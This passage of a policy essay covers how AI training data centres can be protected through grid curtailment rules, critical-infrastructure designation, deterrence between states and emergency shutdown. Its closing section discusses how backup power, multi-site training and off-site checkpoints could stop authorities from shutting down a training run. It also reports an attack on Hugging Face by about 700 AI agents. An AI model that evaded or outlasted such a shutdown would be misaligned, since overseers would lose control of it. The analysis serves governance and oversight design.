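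| SPP (central states) | A non-firm service for up to seven years, and another that cuts sites to zero when local prices exceed $25 per MWh |
| NYISO (New York) | Firm, non-firm and zero-withdrawal service |
| MISO (Midwest and South) | Flexible service with a price trigger well above SPP's |
| CAISO (California) | An interim flexible connection, with local utilities in the lead |
| ISO-NE (New England) | Firm service only for sites that bring new power supply |

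These are proposals, and FERC may change or reject them. PJM wants its new services to take effect on 16 March 2027. It also wants to study new sites and new power stations together in a 12-month process, and expects to open the first application window in late November 2027, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). An operator that applied then would probably not get results before late 2028.

Under PJM's proposal, a customer on one of the three new services must show that it can reduce its demand within five minutes of an instruction. Training is well suited to this because saving a checkpoint can take far less than five minutes. Cooling pumps, storage and chips that serve users need a steadier supply, so an operator might buy firm service for those and non-firm service for the training load.

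Suppose the grid operator cuts power to a 100,000-chip cluster 20 times a year for two hours each time, and each restart takes 30 minutes. The cluster's operator loses 50 hours of computing a year, worth $10 million. If non-firm service lets the site open a year earlier, the cluster's operator gains 8,760 hours, enough to make up for 175 years of such cuts. This assumes the cluster's operator already owns the chips and would otherwise leave them idle.

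The penalty for missing a curtailment is a much bigger risk. PJM would suspend the service for 120 days after the first miss and end it after the second. If the suspension left all 100,000 chips without power, it would cost $576 million. A faulty controller or an unread message could cause that loss, so a rehearsal at $200,000 an hour is cheap by comparison.

### Texas: cutting large sites first by law

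Texas passed Senate Bill 6 in 2025. Under the law, when ERCOT orders utilities to disconnect customers to save the grid, they can now cut off any non-critical site that takes power at transmission voltage and connected after 31 December 2025, according to Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*. The exceptions are critical gas facilities and certain critical industrial customers, according to Law360's *How New Law Transforms Large-Load Power Projects in Texas*. The industrial category is for sites where a power cut could endanger lives, so an ordinary training site is unlikely to qualify.

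The law also created a voluntary programme through which ERCOT can pay sites of 75 MW or more to reduce demand in an expected emergency, with 24 hours' notice. A day's warning is ample for a training site, and the payment offsets part of the lost computing. A site that joins could still lose its remaining supply if the emergency gets worse.

Crusoe, the company that developed OpenAI's Abilene site, wanted to connect a second computing load alongside Goodnight Wind, an existing wind farm in Texas. Such arrangements need a study by ERCOT, which can take up to 120 days, and then a decision by the state commission within another 60, according to the Texas Secretary of State. White & Case reports that the commission required the second load to disconnect completely, without compensation, when ERCOT instructs it to in a transmission emergency.

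The commission heard an argument that curtailing the first load was enough, but concluded that keeping the second one running would defeat the purpose of making generation available to the grid, according to Utility Dive. It also put ERCOT's needs ahead of concerns about the data centre's hardware, because the company had voluntarily accepted the risk in exchange for a faster connection. An operator that signs a similar agreement should assume that the grid will come first in an emergency, and design its cooling and shutdown procedures accordingly.

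A training run could resume after a long power emergency, but the outage would be expensive. Disconnections during the 2021 Texas winter storm lasted about 70 hours. An outage of that length would cost a 100,000-chip cluster about $14 million in lost computing, though a checkpoint would preserve the work. The operator would also have to keep the cooling water from freezing while the chips produced no heat.

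### A different division of powers in Britain

In Great Britain, one national regulator, Ofgem, oversees both the transmission companies and the local network companies. Under the Electricity Act 1989, a minister can direct these companies to take measures to secure their installations. The government's emergency code for long shortages provides for rotating power cuts and protects sites that meet national criteria, such as major hospitals.

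A British data centre operator cannot give its network company orders either, but it can ask the same national government for both a better-guarded substation and protection from power cuts. If the government refuses, the operator has nowhere else in the country to go. An American company that dislikes the curtailment law in Texas can build in another state, and states that want the investment have a reason to offer better terms.

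### What is feasible for a private operator

Some protection requires public authority and cannot be secured by contract alone. The Institute for Progress has proposed that the federal government help AI companies obtain power and permits in return for security commitments. The proposal aims to prevent the theft of models, but the government could attach conditions about continuity of supply in the same way. The table assumes that the operator has the ordinary building and environmental permits for its own site.

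| Aim | What the operator can do alone | What it can contract for | What needs government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve training progress | Store checkpoints elsewhere; keep batteries for an orderly stop | Warning before planned cuts | Nothing |
| Depend less on one supply route | Build an on-site plant; split work between sites | A second feed with separate routes and upstream sources | Permits for new lines; power to acquire land from unwilling owners |
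| Protect electrical equipment | Guard, separate and stock spares for its own equipment | Walls, guards and spares at the utility's substation; a share in pooled transformers | An order to protect a utility's site; authority to stop drones |
| Understand upstream risks | Record voltage at its own connection | Repair times, maintenance dates and shared causes of failure | Access to restricted grid information |
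| Return quickly after an outage | Prepare to restart in stages | Joint exercises and an agreed restart plan | Priority over other customers |
| Limit the harm from curtailment | Save work and move urgent jobs | Firm service for essential equipment; notice and payment for voluntary cuts | Rules on who loses power first; exemption from mandatory cuts |
| Withstand a military attack | Choose a safer location; keep copies and chips elsewhere | Computing capacity in another region | Air defence and protection of the wider grid |

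## Do governments treat AI training sites as critical infrastructure, and should they?

A private operator cannot buy air defence or priority for electricity during a shortage. Governments usually reserve these protections for infrastructure they class as critical, and they increasingly attach duties to that status. Most of the rules are meant to protect services that people use every day. A site that only trains models provides no such service, so it is often unclear whether it qualifies.

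| Place | Position in late 2026 | What the operator gets | What it must do | Does it cover a site that only trains models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Critical national infrastructure since 2024; a bill adding duties is in Parliament | A government team, access to security agencies, coordination with emergency services | Nothing yet; security measures and incident reports under the bill | Yes, above 10 MW, or 1 MW if the site also serves others |
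| EU | Cybersecurity rules for data centre and cloud providers | Advice from national cybersecurity teams | Risk management and incident reports | Probably not, if a company trains on its own site |
| US | No data centre sector | Voluntary help | No security duties for data centres as such | No |
| Russia | Decree on badly protected facilities | Nothing specified | Prevent and repair damage, or risk losing control of the site | Yes, if the president considers it important |

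### Britain: status first, duties later

The British government classed data centres as critical national infrastructure on 12 September 2024, alongside energy and water. The announcement, *Data centres to be given massive boost and protections from cyber criminals*, lists the benefits: a team of senior officials monitors threats to the industry, operators get priority access to agencies such as the National Cyber Security Centre, and the government coordinates the emergency services after an incident. It doesn't mention money, guards or priority for electricity.

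The status came without minimum security requirements. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would add them, with the communications regulator Ofcom as supervisor. According to the UK government's *Data centres*, a policy paper updated in March 2026, the bill covers data centres with at least 1 MW of computing load, or at least 10 MW if the site serves only its owner. A facility with 100,000 GPUs has about 109 MW of computing load, so the bill would cover it even if it only trained its owner's models.

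Operators would have to manage risks, limit the effects of incidents and report serious ones. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* gives the deadlines as 24 hours for a first notice and 72 hours for a full one. Operators would also have to report near misses, including cases where an intruder has gained access but not yet done any damage. Ministers could order an operator to take specific steps for national security, and regulators could extend the rules to important suppliers of cooling and power equipment.

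These duties are awkward to apply to a training site. A run on 100,000 GPUs stops dozens of times a day because chips fail. Reporting every stop would be pointless, and the bill probably doesn't require it, because it defines a data centre service as the building and its power, cooling and security systems. A cooling failure that halted training for a day is a harder case. Later regulations will have to specify whether its impact is "significant" if no customer noticed.

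The most serious breaches could bring a fine of £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. For a company with a turnover of £10 billion, that is £400 million, several times the $64 million to $128 million estimated earlier for hardening the building of a 100,000-chip facility. The threat of a fine could persuade an operator to pay for protection it would not otherwise consider worthwhile. However, the bill requires only "appropriate and proportionate" measures, so an operator could still argue that an attack is too unlikely to justify the expense.

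None of this is in force. The House of Commons finished with the bill in June, according to MLex's *UK cyber bill document sets out proposed changes to NIS framework* (2026). The government tabled another amendment on 19 October, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Gowling WLG's *Regulating data centres* explains that even after the bill becomes law, its duties will start only through further regulations.

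### The European Union: who uses the site

Jabbour points out in *When data centres become targets* that the EU's main cybersecurity directive, NIS2, lists data centre and cloud providers among its highly critical sectors. These providers must manage risks to their systems, including physical risks. They must also warn the authorities within 24 hours of a significant incident and send a fuller notification within 72 hours. National response teams can then advise them.

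The directive's preamble excludes data centres that a company owns and runs for its own purposes. The data centre rules might therefore not apply to an AI company that trains models in its own building, even though they would cover a landlord renting the same building to that company. The directive might still cover the AI company for another reason, such as selling cloud services. Britain's 10 MW threshold avoids this gap.

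A companion directive on critical entities covers sabotage, natural disasters and other physical threats. It exempts digital infrastructure from its main duties because NIS2 already requires protection against all hazards. Governments may still offer exercises, advice and, where the public interest justifies it, money to the companies they identify as critical.

Singapore has chosen to license data centres instead. Lee (2026), in *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*, reports that about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres will need a licence under a law passed in October. The regulator can fine companies up to 1 million Singapore dollars or 10% of their turnover in the country. It may also act against operators that break their economic promises.

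### The United States: no sector of its own

A presidential memorandum of April 2024, NSM-22, divides US critical infrastructure into 16 sectors and gives each a lead agency. Data centres are not one of these sectors. Individual data centres can fall under existing sectors, such as information technology, but no agency is responsible for data centres as a group. *Securing the Stack*, a June 2026 report from the American Security Project, a think tank, likewise finds that the industry has no designation, although Lee (2025), in *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that the memorandum designated data centres as a critical part of US infrastructure.

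Federal security rules depend on whose data a site handles. Commercial clouds that host federal systems must meet the physical and cyber requirements of a programme called FedRAMP. A site that trains a private company's model does not have to meet them, and no general federal rule requires background checks for its staff.

Federal policy treats training sites as a construction priority. Executive Order 14318, signed in July 2025, speeds up permits for data centres that add more than 100 MW of load for AI, explicitly including training. A bill in Congress, H.R. 5927, would extend the Defense Production Act to designated AI infrastructure projects. That act lets the government put chosen orders ahead of others, so the bill could in principle help an operator get a transformer sooner by delaying buyers ahead of it in the queue.

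The American Security Project wants the president or Congress to make AI data centres the 17th critical infrastructure sector, using the executive order's 100 MW threshold. That would cover the largest training sites, giving them a lead agency and bringing them under incident-reporting rules designed for critical infrastructure.

### Russia: protect the site or lose control of it

On 24 August 2026, Vladimir Putin signed Decree No. 604, which lets the state take over management of a private business that endangers critical infrastructure. Morgan Lewis' *Russia’s President Adopts New Decree on Forced Takeover of Businesses* (2026) lists the grounds, which include taking security measures late, countering drones ineffectively and restoring a damaged facility too slowly. The president decides each case.

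The administrator, by default the federal property agency, gets all the owner's powers except the right to sell. There is no time limit, and income from the property pays for its upkeep, according to Meduza's *Here's what we know about Putin's decree empowering the Russian state* (2026). Deputy prime minister Denis Manturov said this was not nationalisation. But some foreign companies that Russia put under the same procedure, such as the brewer Baltika, later changed owners.

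The decree covers communications, energy, several other industries, and any facility important to security, the economy or daily life. According to The Record's *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats*, the decree mainly affects data centres that host systems for government agencies, banks and large service providers. A training site would rank low in the K1 to K3 scheme, but the decree is broad enough to cover it.

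The Kremlin's defence is that owners often neglect security. Some probably do, and the threat of losing their property gives them a strong reason to stop. *Panicked Putin Reaches for Nationalization Button*, published by the US think tank CEPA, argues that protecting businesses from foreign attack is the government's job. This objection is strongest where the owner lacks the legal means to comply. A Russian company that wants to jam drones has to hire licensed guards, get approval from the Defence Ministry and a ruling from the radio frequency commission, and register with another agency.

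Owners also cannot tell from the decree whether they have done enough. It does not specify who pays for protection, and it sets no repair deadline, so it is unclear whether the roughly three weeks Yandex needed to restore its key services after the October strikes would count as late. According to a leaked document from the oil company Rosneft, cited by The Record, many of the available defences cannot guarantee safety from explosions or debris. An owner could therefore install every available defence and still face a takeover for ineffective measures.

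### The case for an AI sector

The US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation makes a broader proposal than the American Security Project's. Its paper *The Invisible Backbone* proposes a critical infrastructure sector covering the development, training, deployment and operation of AI, including data centres and chip manufacturing. A lead agency would share threat intelligence, set security standards with the industry and identify the most important companies.

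ARI applies four tests that CISA has proposed for a new sector: whether its members provide common functions, whether disrupting them would be debilitating, whether existing rules manage the risk poorly, and whether coordination would help. The second test is the difficult one for training, because models already in service keep working if a training run stops. ARI's examples concern AI in use, such as reviewing drug applications, planning military logistics and detecting fraud.

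Jabbour's argument has the same limit. He compares AI computing to a utility because payments, logistics and health care increasingly depend on inference, and he cites a McKinsey forecast that inference will make up more than half of AI computing by 2030. That is a good reason to protect sites that serve users, whose steady work he contrasts with "episodic R&D training runs".

A training site has some public value as reserve computing capacity. If an attack destroyed a site where 50,000 chips served hospitals and banks, a company with a training cluster of 100,000 chips could in principle lend half of them. At $2 per chip-hour, this would cost the company $2.4 million a day. Competitors are unlikely to arrange this by themselves, because the software, network links and contracts must be ready beforehand. A lead agency could organise it.

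A second benefit, for training sites as much as any others, is better information. The American Security Project argues that data centre operators rarely tell the public or the authorities about intrusions because nothing requires them to. It also writes that anti-AI groups have attacked generators and other outdoor equipment with homemade explosives, but gives no dates or places. A reporting duty would give operators and insurers some basis for estimating how often such attacks happen. They now have to guess, and nearly every decision about how much protection to buy depends on that estimate.

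### The case against

Designation costs companies money even if no incident occurs. In Britain, regulators will be able to recover their full costs from the companies they supervise. According to Mondaq, Microsoft has complained that a cloud provider running its own data centres could face two sets of duties for the same operation. A company with several gigawatt sites can absorb such costs more easily than a small competitor.

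A bigger objection is that if taxpayers covered even part of the cost of protection, much of the benefit could go to a few of the world's richest companies. The American Security Project wants at least $2 billion of additional investment in cyber and physical defences by 2030. At the earlier estimate for hardening buildings, that would cover 1,700 to 3,400 MW of computing. The three largest US sites already have about 2,800 MW between them.

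A company that loses a training run bears nearly all of the loss itself, so it already has a reason to pay for protection. Public support makes more sense when an outage harms people who had no say in how well the site was protected. But public support can also encourage bad decisions, because an operator that expects the state to guard its campus may be more willing to build in a dangerous place.

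Registration under the British plan would tell an attacker little, because it requires only a name, an address, contact details and representatives. Inspection records and incident reports are more sensitive, because a regulator that holds them for every large site becomes a target itself. The regulator could reduce this risk by reviewing detailed plans at the site and not keeping copies.

The US government has also turned down new sectors before. In 2024 it left space systems and the bioeconomy off the list, explaining that space was already part of many sectors and that the risks to the bioeconomy were not distinctive enough. ARI replies that AI does have distinctive risks, such as poisoned training data and stolen weights. But these are risks to the integrity and secrecy of models. A burnt power transformer is much the same problem at a training site as at a steelworks, so ARI's reply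 does little to justify special protection for the power supply.

A government can adopt some of these measures without the others. Threat warnings and incident reports cost little enough to cover every large site, including those that only train models. Public money and priority for power are easier to justify for chips that others depend on. But a site can switch from training to serving users in a few days, so the rules would have to depend on how its chips are being used at the time.

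### Would better protection make a conflict more likely?

Governments may also want to protect training because they believe leadership in AI will decide the balance of power. On that view, losing a year of training would harm a country even if no service stopped. But rivals who share the belief have a reason to attack training sites.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a theory of deterrence based on the vulnerability of AI data centres. They argue that a state with far superior AI could dominate its rivals, or could lose control of the system and endanger everyone, so rivals have a strong motive to stop such a project before it succeeds. Rivals also have the means, from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, because the project depends on large, fragile facilities. A government that understands this will expect sabotage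 if it seeks dominance, and so will hold back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

If deterrence works only while each side can still damage the other's AI projects, a government that puts its largest clusters in bunkers may appear to be preparing a bid for dominance. No operator's budget accounts for this risk of hardening. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 partly because of a similar worry.

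Ordinary protection matters much less in this respect, since fences and background checks would not stop a foreign military. The case of a spare transformer is less clear, because it shortens an outage whatever caused the damage, but a state could destroy the chips instead.

Researchers at RAND and other critics have questioned whether this kind of deterrence would work, and their objections concern detection, escalation and dispersal.

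It is difficult to tell whether a data centre is answering customers' questions or training a system that a rival would consider intolerable. Its size reveals little about its work, and satellite images do not show what its chips are doing. A rival that relied on such evidence could miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one.

The nuclear comparison is weakest on escalation. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas sabotage to stop an AI project would come before any attack, at a threshold the two sides may never have agreed on. The victim might see it as an act of war and strike back. The Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centres do not show whether sabotage would stay limited, because a war was already under way.

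Spreading a project across several locations limits the damage sabotage can do. A project that keeps checkpoints in another region would lose its chips, but not its training progress, if its main site were destroyed. Training across several sites would force an attacker to hit more than one. Still, replacing 100,000 chips and the building around them could take years, and a rival might only want to cause a long delay.

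A model by Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, suggests a less stable outcome, although it is not a reply to Hendrycks and his co-authors. It describes how a country's AI capability depends on chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers. A rival can try to degrade any of these, by force or by indirect means such as cyberattacks and economic pressure. Each country therefore has reasons both to expand its own supply and to damage the other's, which can produce an arms race. The model has no numbers yet, and Clancy and Naugle accept that its main assumptions are open to debate. It supports the claim that states have a motive and several ways to attack training compute, but it gives no reason to expect that the threat of attack would make either side hold back.

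A private operator cannot settle this dispute, but most of its protective measures make sense either way. Fire walls, spares and remote copies are worth having because equipment fails and buildings burn. But bunkers and air defences protect mainly against states, so the government that approves them should consider how rival states will interpret them.

### Does protected power make an emergency shutdown harder?

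*An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that members of the House of Lords have called for the British government to have the power to stop an AI system in an emergency. Lord Clement-Jones proposed adding this power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill as a last resort, and a US bill on the same subject is at an early stage, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. In support of other amendments to the British bill, peers cited the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face by about 700 AI agents, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*.

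The British government rejected the call for an AI kill switch on 11 September. Its spokesperson said that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK would not prevent their development or misuse elsewhere, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026). LBC and TechRadar describe a debate about who may order a shutdown, and neither reports anyone asking whether backup power would interfere with one.

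Backup power could make it harder for the authorities to shut down a training site from outside. Cutting the grid supply would immediately halt a cluster with no batteries or generators. A site with diesel backup could run for days on stored fuel, and one with its own gas plant could continue until somebody closed the pipeline. Training across several sites would make a shutdown harder still, because the authorities would have to cut them all off.

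The best reply is that backup power protects a site against losing its supply, but staff can still switch the site off. They can open the breakers that feed the racks whether the electricity comes from the grid, a battery or a turbine. Some sites will need fast controls anyway to meet the five-minute limit in PJM's proposed services. A government can order the operator to stop a training run if the law allows it.

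The reply fails if the operator refuses, or if staff can no longer trust the software that controls the power. A hard-wired switch, like those that guard machines against intruders, solves the second problem if it disconnects the racks from every power source at once and leaves the cooling pumps running. Requiring two people to operate it would reduce the risk of misuse by an insider. A false alarm would do about as much harm as a short power outage, which is much less than the harm from almost any emergency that would justify using the switch.

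If the operator refuses to shut down the site, officials need the legal right to enter it and enough technical knowledge to find the switch. Even then, they would stop only the chips in that building. A saved copy of the model could start again elsewhere, so checkpoints stored off-site to protect a training run from fire would undermine a shutdown more than the site's batteries or generators would.
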